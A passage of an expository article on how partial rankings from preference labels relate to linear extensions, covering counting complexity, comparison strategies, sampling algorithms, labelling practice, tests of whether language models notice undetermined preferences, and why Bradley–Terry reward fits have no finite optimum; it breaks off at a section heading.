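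A judge's best-of-five label supplies only 2.3 bits of the full ranking, and the completion supplies the other 4.6. The completion's share is larger if a developer collects eight responses to a prompt and has judges compare them in four separate pairs. Each comparison halves the number of possible rankings, leaving 8!/2⁴ = 2,520. The labels then supply 4 of the 15.3 bits in a full ranking, and the completion supplies 11.3.

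This measure counts every extension equally. A developer who has good reason to consider some extensions more likely than others needs fewer bits, on average, to identify one. The measure also gives the order of the two worst responses the same weight as the order of the two best, although training towards high scores depends more on the top of the ranking.

### Responses judged on yes/no criteria

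Developers often check responses against several yes/no criteria, such as the tests for a computer program, and can compare the responses by Pareto dominance. Yamashita and colleagues train models on these comparisons, using a likelihood that sums over the linear extensions. With K criteria, there are 2ᴷ combinations of passes and failures. If we have one response for each combination, the resulting partial order is a Boolean lattice. A real batch of responses would lack some combinations and repeat others, but the full lattice shows how quickly the number of extensions grows.

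For K = 3 we can count the extensions by hand. We label each response by the criteria it passes. The response 123 always comes first, and the response that passes nothing always comes last. The six responses between them are the three that pass two criteria (12, 13 and 23) and the three that pass one (1, 2 and 3).

The two-pass responses can appear in 3! = 6 orders, and by symmetry each order allows the same number of extensions. In the order 12, 13, 23, response 1 must come below 12 and 13, and responses 2 and 3 must come below 23. If 1 goes above 23, only the order of 2 and 3 remains open, which gives two extensions. If 1 goes below 23, then 1, 2 and 3 can follow in any order, which gives six. The total is 6 × (2 + 6) = 48.

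Larger cases need a computer. Madore's entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, *Number of total orders extending inclusion on P({1,...,n})*, lists the counts up to K = 6. Brouwer and Christensen (2017) confirmed them with the recursion over maximal options and added K = 7 in *Counterexamples to conjectures about Subset Takeaway and counting linear extensions*. The last three columns of the table follow from these counts.

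| K | Responses | Linear extensions | Bits in a full ranking | Bits from the completion | Completion's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 48 | 15.3 | 5.6 | 37% |
| 4 | 16 | 1,680,384 | 44.3 | 20.7 | 47% |
| 5 | 32 | 14,807,804,035,657,359,360 | 117.7 | 63.7 | 54% |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.4 × 10⁵³ | 296.0 | 176.6 | 60% |
| 7 | 128 | about 6.3 × 10¹³⁷ | 716.2 | 457.8 | 64% |

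From K = 5 onwards, more of the information in the ranking comes from the completion than from the test results, and the completion's share keeps rising slowly. Chan and Pak show that a completion adds K − ½ log₂ K bits per response, plus an amount that stays bounded as K grows. A full ranking contains roughly K − 1.4 bits per response. The ratio of the two approaches 1, so for a very large number of criteria, almost all the information comes from the completion.

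Such responses are often scored by counting how many criteria each one passes. The extensions that agree with this score list the responses layer by layer, so the antichain bound for those layers gives their number. For K = 3 this is 1! × 3! × 3! × 1! = 36, or three quarters of the 48 extensions. The other twelve put a one-pass response above a two-pass response. The proportion that agrees falls to 25 percent for K = 4, 1.3 percent for K = 5 and 0.0015 percent for K = 6. Ranking by pass count is therefore compatible with Pareto dominance, but with six criteria, nearly all compatible rankings put some response above another that passes more criteria.

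### The best next question

When a developer asks for one more comparison, the answer eliminates every extension that disagrees with it. Comparing some pairs reduces the number of extensions much more reliably than comparing others. The table shows how each open pair in the running example divides the ten extensions.

| Comparison | First response higher | Second response higher |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | 4 | 6 |
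| a and d | 7 | 3 |
| a and e | 9 | 1 |
| b and c | 1 | 9 |
| b and d | 3 | 7 |
| b and e | 6 | 4 |

Comparing a with e could eliminate nine extensions or only one. Comparing a with c, or b with e, leaves at most six extensions. Comparing a with c also decides which response is at the top.

If the judge prefers a to c, the four remaining extensions differ only in where b goes among c, d and e, and two more comparisons settle its position. If the judge prefers c, comparing a with d splits the six remaining extensions evenly, and at most two further comparisons finish the ranking. Four comparisons are therefore always enough, but three may not be, because three yes/no answers have only eight possible combinations and there are ten extensions.

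Sergey Kislitsyn and Michael Fredman independently conjectured that every finite partial order that is not a chain has a pair x, y such that x is above y in at least one third and at most two thirds of the extensions. If this 1/3–2/3 conjecture is true, a developer can always find a comparison that eliminates at least a third of the remaining extensions, whichever way the judge answers.

The conjecture would be false with any fraction larger than one third. If the only known ranking is a ≻ b, and c is unranked against both, the extensions are abc, acb and cab. The only unranked pairs are a with c and b with c, and comparing either pair splits the extensions two to one.

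Mathematicians have proved slightly weaker versions. In 1984 Jeff Kahn and Michael Saks showed that there is always a pair of items for which each of the two possible orders appears in at least 3/11 of the extensions, or 27.3 percent. Graham Brightwell, Stefan Felsner and William Trotter raised this to (5 − √5)/10, or 27.6 percent, in 1995.

Their bound stood for three decades because it is exact for a certain infinite partial order, and the known methods did not distinguish finite orders from infinite ones. In that order, the options form a sequence with no beginning or end, and each option is open only against its two immediate neighbours. Finite pieces of the sequence have pairs near their ends that split more evenly, at about 38 to 62 percent. Aires, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture*, use this difference to improve the 1995 bound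 for all finite orders by a fixed amount, which they describe as microscopically small and do not calculate.

The full conjecture holds in many special cases. Nati Linial proved it in 1984 for orders of width two, which include the running example. Gupta (2026) verified it by computer for every partial order on up to 14 options in *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements*. Among these orders, the only ones whose best split is exactly one third to two thirds are stacks of single options and copies of the three-option example.

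Orders that leave many pairs open can be split more evenly. *Proof of the Kahn–Saks Conjecture* (Aires, 2026) shows that the best split approaches one half as the width grows. An earlier result extends this to any order in which some option is open against enough others. Any counterexample to the 1/3–2/3 conjecture, if one exists, must therefore be close to a total order, with each option open against at most some fixed number of others.

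These fractions limit how many comparisons a developer needs to complete a ranking. The worst case requires at least log₂ e(P) comparisons. The 1995 bound guarantees that about 2.14 times that number are enough, and the conjecture, if true, would lower the factor to about 1.71. For the 64 responses in the Boolean lattice with K = 6, the worst case requires at least 177 comparisons, and about 380 are enough, or about 300 if the conjecture is true. The lattice has 1,351 open pairs, so a developer who chooses questions well can infer the order of most of them by transitivity.

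Marcin Peczarski's Gold Partition Conjecture would lower the factor from 1.71 to 1.44. It states that two comparisons can be chosen in advance so that the number of extensions left after the first, plus the number left after both, is at most the original number. Gupta verified this conjecture too, for up to 14 options. For the running example, it gives a limit of 4.8 comparisons, which rounds down to the four that are necessary.

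Finding exactly which comparison splits the extensions most evenly requires counting them. *Tight Bounds for Sorting Under Partial Information* (2024) notes that Kahn and Saks's method takes exponential time for this reason. Faster algorithms use comparisons that may split the extensions less evenly. *Simpler Optimal Sorting from a Directed Acyclic Graph* (2024) describes one that needs at most a constant multiple of log₂ e(P) comparisons. Its running time is at most proportional to the sum of the number of options, the number of recorded comparisons and log₂ e(P).

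All these limits assume that the judge answers every question and never makes a mistake. Real judges are less consistent, and a single wrong answer eliminates the correct ranking. When criteria conflict, there may be no correct ranking. In the lattice with K = 3, comparing the response that passes only criterion 1 with the one that passes only criterion 2 splits the 48 extensions exactly in half, because swapping the two criteria turns every extension that ranks one of these responses higher into an extension that ranks the other higher. No question is guaranteed to eliminate more extensions, but to answer this one the judge has to decide which criterion matters more.

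## How hard is it to count or sample the extensions?

Topological sorting finds one linear extension quickly, even for a large dataset, but counting all the extensions is much harder. Listing a billion per second, a program would need about 470 years for the 32 responses in the Boolean lattice with K = 5. Better methods count without listing, but nobody knows one that is fast for every partial order. In 1991 Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved that such a method would also solve a large family of other counting problems, none of which has a known fast algorithm.

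### Counting problems and #P

Many computational problems involve deciding whether anything satisfies a given set of conditions. In 3-satisfiability, the input is a formula such as (x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w), and the question is whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every bracket true. The class NP consists of yes/no problems of this kind for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1979, consists of the corresponding problems of counting the solutions.

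Counting linear extensions belongs to #P because a computer can quickly check a proposed ranking against the recorded comparisons. A problem is #P-complete if it belongs to #P and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in #P. One example is #3SAT, which is counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. Its difficulty is unsurprising, since even deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete. Valiant also found that counting can be equally hard when finding a single solution is easy, which Arenas, Schild and Subercaseaux (2026) call striking in *Hardness of Counting Orderings*. Counting linear extensions is this hard, even though every partial order has one and the removal procedure finds it quickly.

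A polynomial-time algorithm for a #P-complete problem would imply P = NP, since anyone who can count solutions can tell whether there are any. By Toda's theorem, it would also make it possible to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time. This hierarchy extends NP to questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every" a fixed number of times. One such question is whether some setting of a formula's first ten variables makes it true for every setting of the others. Dittmer and Pak (2018), in *Counting Linear Extensions of Restricted Posets*, therefore describe #P-completeness as extremely strong evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm. It is not a proof, because nobody has ruled out P = NP.

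### Brightwell and Winkler's proof

Brightwell and Winkler's proof is a reduction from #3SAT, as the slides *Counting Linear Extensions of Sparse Posets* (2016) note. It shows how a fast program for counting extensions could count the satisfying assignments of any formula. If the formula has k variables, the number of satisfying assignments, s, is between 0 and 2ᵏ.

The proof finds the remainder of s on division by each of several primes. For each prime p, it constructs partial orders whose extension counts determine this remainder, and the fast program supplies the counts. The simplest reduction, turning the formula into a partial order with exactly s extensions, fails when the formula has no satisfying assignment, because every partial order has at least one extension.

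The last step recovers s from its remainders. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders of a whole number after division by several different primes determine the number if it is smaller than the product of the primes. Suppose the formula has four variables, so s is at most 16, and s leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5 and remainder 4 when divided by 7. The first remainder narrows s to 1, 6, 11 or 16, and only 11 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7, so s is 11.

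The primes must be small, because the partial orders grow with p, but the product of the primes must exceed 2ᵏ. Brightwell and Winkler use the fact that, for k ≥ 4, the primes between k and k² have a product of at least 2ᵏ × k!. For k = 4, these primes are 5, 7, 11 and 13, whose product is 5,005. The procedure therefore needs only polynomially many counts, on partial orders of polynomial size.

### Orders with two levels

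A partial order has height two if its longest chain has two members. Preference data have height two if no response is chosen in one comparison and rejected in another. Brightwell and Winkler suspected that counting linear extensions was still #P-complete for such orders but thought that a proof would need an entirely different construction. Dittmer and Pak proved it in 2018 by building on Brightwell and Winkler's 1991 result and using remainders in the same way.

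The construction starts with any partial order P on n options. Each option x gets a lower copy x and an upper copy x′. In the new order, x′ beats x, and y′ beats x whenever y ≻ x in P. No other pairs are ranked, so the new order has height two.

In some extensions of the new order, lower and upper copies alternate from bottom to top. The first upper copy must then come from the same element as the first lower copy, the second upper copy from the same element as the second lower copy, and so on. The copies therefore form n adjacent pairs, and the order of the pairs is an extension of P. Exactly e(P) extensions alternate in this way.

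To separate these from the rest, Dittmer and Pak take a prime p larger than n and add p − 2 extra options below each upper copy, with no other rankings. The number of ways to insert the extra options into an extension of the smaller order is a multiple of p if the extension does not alternate. If it does alternate, the number leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p when n is even and p − 1 when n is odd. The total count therefore equals e(P) modulo p when n is even and −e(P) modulo p when n is odd.

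These remainders come from binomial coefficients. If the copies alternate, there are C(kp − 1, p − 2) ways to choose positions for the extra options below the kth upper copy, and p does not divide this number. If they do not alternate, the highest upper copy that is out of place contributes C(kp, p − 2) instead, a multiple of p.

A case with two options can be checked by hand. With p = 3, there is one extra option below each upper copy, for six options in total. The new order has 80 extensions if the original two options are unranked and 70 if one beats the other. Dividing these numbers by 3 leaves remainders of 2 and 1, the correct values of e(P). For larger orders, e(P) can be as large as n!, but the product of the primes between n and n² is large enough to recover it from its remainders.

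Arenas and colleagues proved the height-two result again without using primes or the 1991 theorem. They count exact covers, which are selections from a family of three-item sets that together include every item exactly once. Their partial order has one lower option for each set and q upper options for each item. The number of extensions, divided by the factorial of the number of options, is a ratio of two polynomials in q. A fast algorithm for counting extensions could compute this ratio at enough whole numbers q to determine both polynomials, which can then be evaluated even at values of q that match no partial order. Near q = −1/3, the terms that correspond to exact covers grow fastest, so the ratio's behaviour there gives the number of exact covers.

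### Orders from two judges

Counting linear extensions is also #P-complete for orders of dimension two, which consist of the comparisons on which two complete rankings agree. So the problem is hard even with only two judges who each rank every item without ties.

In this case, the extensions are also exactly the rankings that can be reached by starting with the first judge's ranking and repeatedly swapping two neighbours that the second judge ranks the other way round. They include both judges' own rankings. In the running example, each of the other eight extensions occurs in some sequence of these swaps from a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e to c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ a ≻ b.

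Dittmer and Pak's proof for dimension two translates a formula into a circuit and then into a pair of rankings. It uses small patterns of swaps that imitate logic gates, which they found by computer. They tested 96 candidate patterns for each gate. Two worked for the gate that swaps two wires, and four worked for the gate that tests whether two wires carry the same value. They know of no other computer-assisted proof of #P-completeness. The theorem appears in their 2018 preprint, but the abstract of the journal version, Dittmer and Pak (2020), lists only height two and a related class of orders built from graphs.

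### Exact counting with a table

A program can compute the sum over maximal options from the previous section much faster by storing and reusing each result. It only needs results for downward-closed sets, which contain everything that any of their options beats, because removing a maximal option from such a set leaves another downward-closed set. To count the rankings of a set, the program removes each maximal option separately and adds up the counts for the sets that remain.

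In the running example, a downward-closed set can contain neither a nor b, b but not a, or both. From the other chain, it can contain no items, only e, both d and e, or all three. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 sets, and the table gives the number of rankings of each.

| | None of c, d, e | e | d, e | c, d, e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a nor b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| a, b | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

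Each entry outside the first row and column is the sum of the entry above it, where a or b is removed, and the entry to its left, where c, d or e is removed. The bottom-right entry is e(P) = 10.

A set of n options has 2ⁿ subsets, so the table has at most 2ⁿ entries. Each entry is a sum of at most n terms, so the running time is at most about n × 2ⁿ. *Approximate Counting of Linear Extensions in Practice* (Talvitie and Koivisto, 2024) gives a figure of about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations for 30 options. An antichain reaches the limit of 2ⁿ entries because every subset of it is downward-closed.

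Known rankings can make the table much smaller. The 64 responses in the Boolean lattice with K = 6 have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets, but only 7,828,354 are downward-closed, so a computer can count the lattice's 1.4 × 10⁵³ extensions exactly. Talvitie and Koivisto report that the best exact programs, which exploit such structure, are practical up to about 60 options.

### A faster exact algorithm

In 2013 Mikko Koivisto asked whether an algorithm could count the extensions of every partial order on n options in time proportional to cⁿ for some c below 2. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2ⁿ* (Oka, 2026) gives one that runs in O*(1.791ⁿ) time, where the asterisk means that polynomial factors are omitted. For 30 options, 1.791ⁿ is about 39 million, compared with about 1.07 billion for 2ⁿ.

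For an antichain, most entries in the standard table are unnecessary, because the table records which options the program has already placed when only their number matters. Oka's algorithm extends this saving to options whose rankings differ. It chooses an antichain B and builds rankings from the bottom up. A member of B is ready once every option it beats has a place, and it must be placed before any option that beats it.

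Suppose two members of B, u and v, are both ready, and option y beats both while z beats only u. The program cannot yet treat u and v alike because their constraints differ. But if it considers only rankings in which y comes before z, counting from the bottom, then u and v both just have to be placed before y. Oka calls y their deadline. Ready options with the same deadline are interchangeable, so the table only needs to record how many there are. When the program places one of them, it multiplies by the number it could have chosen.

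The algorithm has to repeat this calculation for every consistent assignment of deadlines and add the results. There could be a great many assignments, but Oka shows that the number of members of B with each deadline determines the assignment. If the possible deadlines are numbered in the order in which they appear, each member's deadline is the lowest-numbered option that beats it. Any other assignment therefore gives at least one member a higher number and none a lower one. This would make the sum of the numbers larger, which is impossible if each deadline still has the same number of members.

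This method works well if the largest antichain contains more than about 80 percent of the options. Otherwise the options form chains long enough to keep the standard table well below 2ⁿ entries. Using whichever method is faster gives a running time of O*(1.89ⁿ), and a more careful choice of B lowers this to O*(1.791ⁿ). The algorithm needs about as much memory as time, which could limit its practical use.

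Oka's paper is a preprint, so its proofs, unlike Brightwell and Winkler's, have not been peer reviewed. In a disclosure at the end, Oka credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 with developing the ideas of deadlines and identifying assignments by their numbers. OpenAI's ChatGPT helped with the improvement to 1.791ⁿ and with drafting the text and figures. Oka takes responsibility for the result and reports verifying all the proofs and references.

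### Orders that are easy to count

#P-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and Chan and Pak point out that many special classes of partial orders have polynomial-time algorithms. One class consists of forests in which each option has at most one other option directly above it. For these orders, the Björner–Wachs bound from the previous section is exact if we count the options at or below each x instead of those at or above it.

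A knockout tournament produces such a forest, because every response except the winner loses exactly once. With eight responses, the winner has eight responses at or below it, the losing finalist has four, the two losing semi-finalists have two each, and the other four have one each. The tournament therefore leaves 40,320/(8 × 4 × 2 × 2) = 315 possible rankings after seven comparisons.

Extensions are also easy to count for series-parallel orders, which we can build from single options by repeatedly combining two smaller orders, Q and R. In a series combination, everything in Q beats everything in R, and e(P) = e(Q) × e(R). In a parallel combination, nothing in Q is ranked against anything in R, and we multiply e(Q) × e(R) by the number of ways to interleave an extension of Q with one of R. The running example is a parallel combination of two chains. Each chain has one extension, and the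 two can be interleaved in 10 ways, so e(P) = 1 × 1 × 10 = 10.

The smallest order outside this class has four options with a ≻ b, c ≻ d and c ≻ b, and its diagram is shaped like the letter N. It has five extensions, but neither rule applies, because the order is connected and has no top part that beats all the rest. A larger class, the N-free orders, excludes this shape only among direct comparisons, meaning those with no third option in between. Counting is easy for N-free orders of height two, but Arenas and colleagues proved it #P-complete for height three, as Stefan Felsner and Thibault Manneville had conjectured in 2015.

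Orders of bounded width are easy too. If the largest antichain has w members, the options can be divided into w chains, and every downward-closed set consists of some number of options from the bottom of each chain. The table therefore has at most (n/w + 1)ʷ entries, which is polynomial in n for any fixed w. For a hundred options, this bound is less than 41,000 at width 3 but 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, at width 50.

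Exact counting is also practical for some sparse data, where the graph of direct comparisons between options is close to a tree. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and the running time is polynomial when the treewidth is fixed. However, the exponent grows with the treewidth, and Oka cites a result indicating that no algorithm is likely to avoid this.

### Estimating the count from random rankings

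The number of extensions, e(P), is much easier to estimate than to calculate exactly. If we give each of n options an independent random score between 0 and 1, all n! rankings are equally likely, so the scores respect every known preference with probability e(P)/n!. In the running example, this probability is 10/120, or one in twelve.

Harris (2011) describes the same fact geometrically in *Counting Linear Extensions of a Partial Order*. The scores are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional cube, which divides into n! regions of equal volume, one for each ranking. The regions for the linear extensions together form the order polytope, whose volume is e(P)/n!. Computing this volume exactly is therefore as hard as counting extensions, and Brightwell and Winkler used this to prove that computing the volumes of polytopes in general is #P-hard.

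Drawing random points and counting how many land in the polytope works for small examples but not large ones. For the Boolean lattice with K = 6, about one point in 10³⁶ would land there. A better method moves at random from one extension to another.

Alexander Karzanov and Leonid Khachiyan studied a Markov chain for sampling extensions, a random process in which each step depends only on the current ranking. It starts from any extension, which topological sorting can supply. Each step picks two adjacent items in the ranking at random and swaps them with probability one half, unless the partial order already fixes their order.

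From the ranking a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d ≻ e, for example, the chain can swap a with c, c with b, or b with d, each with probability 1/8. It cannot swap d with e. The ranking stays the same with the remaining probability of 5/8.

Swaps can turn any extension into any other. The option that belongs at the bottom of the final ranking moves down one place at a time until it gets there, then the option that belongs second from the bottom does the same, and so on. The starting and final rankings both respect every known preference, so none of these swaps reverses one. Each possible swap is also as likely as its reverse, so in the long run the chain visits all extensions equally often.

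The chain must run until its ranking barely depends on where it started. Karzanov and Khachiyan proved that about n⁶ log n steps are enough for n options, and later work lowered this bound to about n³ log n, which is the correct order of magnitude in the worst case. For 64 options this is about a million steps, ignoring a constant factor. Mark Huber found a way to draw exactly uniform samples in a similar expected time. His method tracks bounds on each option's position and stops when every starting point would lead to the same ranking.

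Random extensions also make it possible to estimate their total number. Brightwell and Winkler's method adds one ranking at a time until the order is total and estimates what share of the extensions survives each addition. In the running example, c is above a in 6 of the 10 extensions. Of these 6, a is above d in 3. Of these 3, d is above b in 2, and e is above b in one of those. Multiplying the shares gives

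6/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/10,

so the original order has ten extensions. In a larger problem, the program estimates each share from a sample. It normally adds the more common direction of each pair, because estimating a very small share accurately would take many samples. A sorting algorithm chooses the pairs, so the program needs only about n log n of them.

Talvitie and Koivisto improved this method by splitting the problem into smaller ones whenever the added rankings allow it. For n options, a relative error of ε and a fixed probability of success, the expected running time is O(ε⁻² n⁵ log² n), the best bound they know of. Halving the error quadruples this bound, and doubling the number of options multiplies it by a little more than 32.

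Such an estimate is unlikely to be possible for #3SAT, because it would distinguish zero from any positive number and so decide whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. This problem does not arise for linear extensions, because every partial order has at least one.

Polynomial running times can still be long. For 30 options and an error of 5 percent, Talvitie and Koivisto calculate that the best earlier bound gives about 4 × 10¹¹ operations, over ten times as many as the exact table. They therefore also developed methods without a polynomial guarantee. One method divides the options into groups, ignores all rankings between groups, and counts the extensions of this simpler order exactly. It then samples from these extensions to estimate what share also respects the ignored rankings. These methods gave accurate estimates for partial orders with several hundred options.

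### Pair shares and mean positions

Sometimes we need the share of extensions that put one option above another. Computing these shares exactly is as hard as counting the extensions. A fast program for exact shares could compute the four fractions in the calculation above, or the corresponding fractions for any other partial order, and multiplying them gives 1/e(P), and therefore e(P).

Brightwell and Winkler proved that computing an option's mean position over all extensions is also #P-complete. The mean position is one plus the sum, over every other option, of the share of extensions that rank that other option higher. In the running example, c is above a in 60 percent of extensions, d in 30 percent, e in 10 percent and b in none, so the mean position of a is 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2. Some people use mean positions to choose a single ranking.

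Sampling estimates both quantities well. With 1,000 independent random extensions, the standard error of a pair share is at most 1.6 percentage points, whatever the number of options. But if each of two options ranks above the other in almost exactly half of the extensions, finding out which ranks higher more often can take a very large sample.

### When training needs the count

Ordinary reward training never counts extensions. The Bradley–Terry loss has one term for each labelled pair, so the computation it requires depends on the number of labels, not on e(P). The hardness results therefore don't make it harder to fit a scalar reward.

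The difficulty of counting extensions matters for a method that averages over them, such as the likelihood that Yamashita and colleagues use. How much it matters depends mainly on the number of responses to each prompt. Preference datasets normally compare responses only to the same prompt, so a developer can treat each prompt as a separate partial order, however many prompts there are. The table needed for an exact count has at most 256 entries for eight responses and 65,536 for sixteen. For 64 responses the limit is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so the developer has to rely on sampling unless known rankings make the table much smaller.

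## How does fitting a scalar reward settle the pairs the data left open?

A developer who fits a scalar reward gets one total ranking without listing the possible ones. Some open pairs disappear before the fitting starts, because the labelling form makes judges choose or the developer deletes the comparisons that judges could not make. The fit ranks all the others, and their order depends on penalties, starting values and the features that responses share.

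### Forced and discarded labels

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on reward learning, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on an overseer's comparisons of short sequences of behaviour. According to Vitalab's 2024 summary of the same name, the overseer could prefer one sequence, call the two equal or report being unable to compare them. An "equal" verdict counted as half a vote for each sequence. The researchers discarded the pairs that the overseer could not compare, so those pairs had no effect on the reward model's training.

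Some forms let annotators choose a tie, so the claim in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) that current practice for language models always forces annotators to choose is slightly too strong. Human evaluators of the language model in *Command A* (2025) could choose "Tie", which counted as half a win for each side. An audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offered the label "Both bad / cannot judge". This is closer to an option for incomparable responses, but it doesn't separate two bad answers from a pair that nobody can judge reliably. Both forms were used to evaluate finished models, not to train a reward.

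Benavoli and colleagues also point out that a person who must choose between incomparable options may choose at random, and so reverse the choice on another day. This looks irrational to a learner that assumes complete preferences. In their model, an AI assistant that learns a person's utility from choices always defers to a rational person. If the person makes errors, the assistant stays under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the person wants. Forced labels can therefore make the instructions of a person with coherent but incomplete preferences look less reliable.

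Other developers remove difficult pairs after labelling. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model of people's preferences between images, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair in the main dataset, and the developers trained only on pairs with more than 95 percent confidence between annotators. *EditScore* (2025) describes a benchmark for reward models in image editing, in which experts sort five images into tiers. A ranking with image 3 on top, 1 and 2 in the middle, and 4 and 5 at the bottom yields eight pairs, because the benchmark leaves out the two pairs whose images share a tier. These filters produce cleaner labels, but a reward model must still score the images in the excluded pairs, and the order it gives them does not affect its accuracy on the benchmark.

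Many developers now use a language model as the judge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines pairwise judging as a choice between exactly two answers. Since such judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, researchers often ask twice with the order swapped. *From Weights to Words* (2026) keeps only the judgements that survived the swap and then fits a Bradley–Terry model. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a judge that may answer "no preference", but when its two verdicts conflict, the program picks a winner at random, which adds a ranking to the tournament that no judge made.

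Forcing a choice between tied responses can recover information. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored responses one at a time used only about 20 different values, and 67 percent of pairs tied. The researchers then had it compare 3,662 tied pairs in which one response was better by their reference standard. It chose one response 97.9 percent of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5 percent. Because all of these pairs had a right answer, the result does not show whether a forced choice is useful when a pair has no right answer.

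### Do language models notice that a pair is open?

In August 2026, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They generated random partial orders on 100 items, gave a model a list of 50, 80 or 150 comparisons, and asked whether one item was preferred to another. If a chain of comparisons connected the two items, the answer followed by transitivity. If not, the correct response was that the list did not determine the preference. They put each type of question to each model 30 times, both as a free-form question and as a multiple-choice question with the option "not enough information to decide". The table gives the share of correct answers for lists of 150 comparisons, where a chain of length nine connected each ranked pair.

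| Model | Unranked pair, free answer | Unranked pair, multiple choice | Ranked pair, free answer | Ranked pair, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

A program that always answered "undetermined" would score 100 percent on the unranked pairs and zero on the ranked ones. On these long lists, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, came close to those scores. With only 50 comparisons, both models answered every ranked and unranked pair correctly, so they could tell the two kinds apart when the search was easy. Claude recognised 13 percent of the unranked pairs even on the short lists. When it gave a definite answer, it usually compared how many other items each item in the pair beat or lost to. Gemini sometimes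 assumed a typing error in the list, and sometimes noted that no chain existed but still chose one of the two items.

The models did worse when asked to rank four items, two of which were missing from the person's list. Hosseini and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it ranked only the two listed items. GPT-5.2, Claude and OSS-120B never did this at any list length, and Gemini did it at most 20 percent of the time, although the prompt included the words "if known". One could defend ranking the missing items below the listed ones, but the list still doesn't determine the order of the two missing items.

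In another test, the models were given a person's complete ranking of 50 items and asked which of two sets of items the person would prefer. The ranking determines the answer if every item in one set can be matched with a different item in the other set that is at least as good. When no such matching existed in either direction, GPT-5.2 identified the answer as undetermined in 17 percent of cases, and the other three models never did. They nearly always chose the set containing the best single item, even against a set of 20 items. This rule is a linear extension of the item-by-item comparison, and the models mostly applied it without stating that it was an assumption. Letting them write code did not help, because they built the same rule into their programs.

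*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found mistakes in the opposite direction. The models were given planning tasks, such as choosing an apartment for a group. Some tasks hid one comparison between neighbouring options in a ranking, which left two linear extensions. The model should take an action that was acceptable under both if there was one, and otherwise ask about the missing comparison. Other tasks left the group's objective unspecified or set constraints that no action could meet. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6 percent of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it already had enough information to act, as were 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors.

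Li and colleagues then tried prompts that specified the answer's format and required evidence, such as the acceptable action under each completion. On a subset of 2,160 tasks, Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6 to 97.6 percent, Claude's from 85.7 to 94.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 92.1 to 97.0. But they told the models that they could ask, so the test resembles the multiple-choice condition of the August study. A labelling prompt that permits only two answers gives even an accurate model no way to report an open pair.

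### Why no finite scores fit best

The finished reward model cannot leave a pair open, even if the judges could. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), which compares human annotators with algorithms, defines a reward model's preference as the response with the higher score. The scores come from the Bradley–Terry fit.

Suppose the training data for the running example contain three labels, a over b, c over d and d over e. The loss on each label is log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. With the five scores from the first section, the gaps are 1.5, 0.3 and 1.4, and the total loss is 0.98. Doubling every score lowers the loss to 0.55, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to 0.05. Larger multiples bring the loss as close to zero as we like, but no finite scores reach zero, so no finite scores maximize the Bradley–Terry likelihood on these labels.

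The argument works for any labels without cycles or contradictions, and for every linear extension of them. If we score the responses in the order of any of the example's ten extensions, the loss approaches zero as we multiply the scores by larger and larger numbers. Likelihood alone is therefore no basis for preferring one extension to another.

In 1957, Lester Ford published the necessary and sufficient condition for finite best-fitting scores to exist and be unique up to adding a constant to all of them. In every split of the options into two non-empty groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. David Hunter used this condition again in 2004 in his work on algorithms for the model. Labels without cycles always fail it, because a maximal option has never lost.

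Disagreement between judges can make the gaps finite. If four judges compare each of the three pairs and split three to one every time, the best-fitting gap in each pair is log 3, or about 1.1 points. But adding 10 to the scores of both a and b changes none of these gaps. The likelihood still does not determine where a and b stand relative to c, d and e, since nobody compared a or b with any of those three.

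Typical reward data are further from meeting Ford's condition than this example. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with data from a public contest between language models. The contest used about 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models, and each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would require on the order of N log N comparisons.

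### How the training procedure chooses the scores

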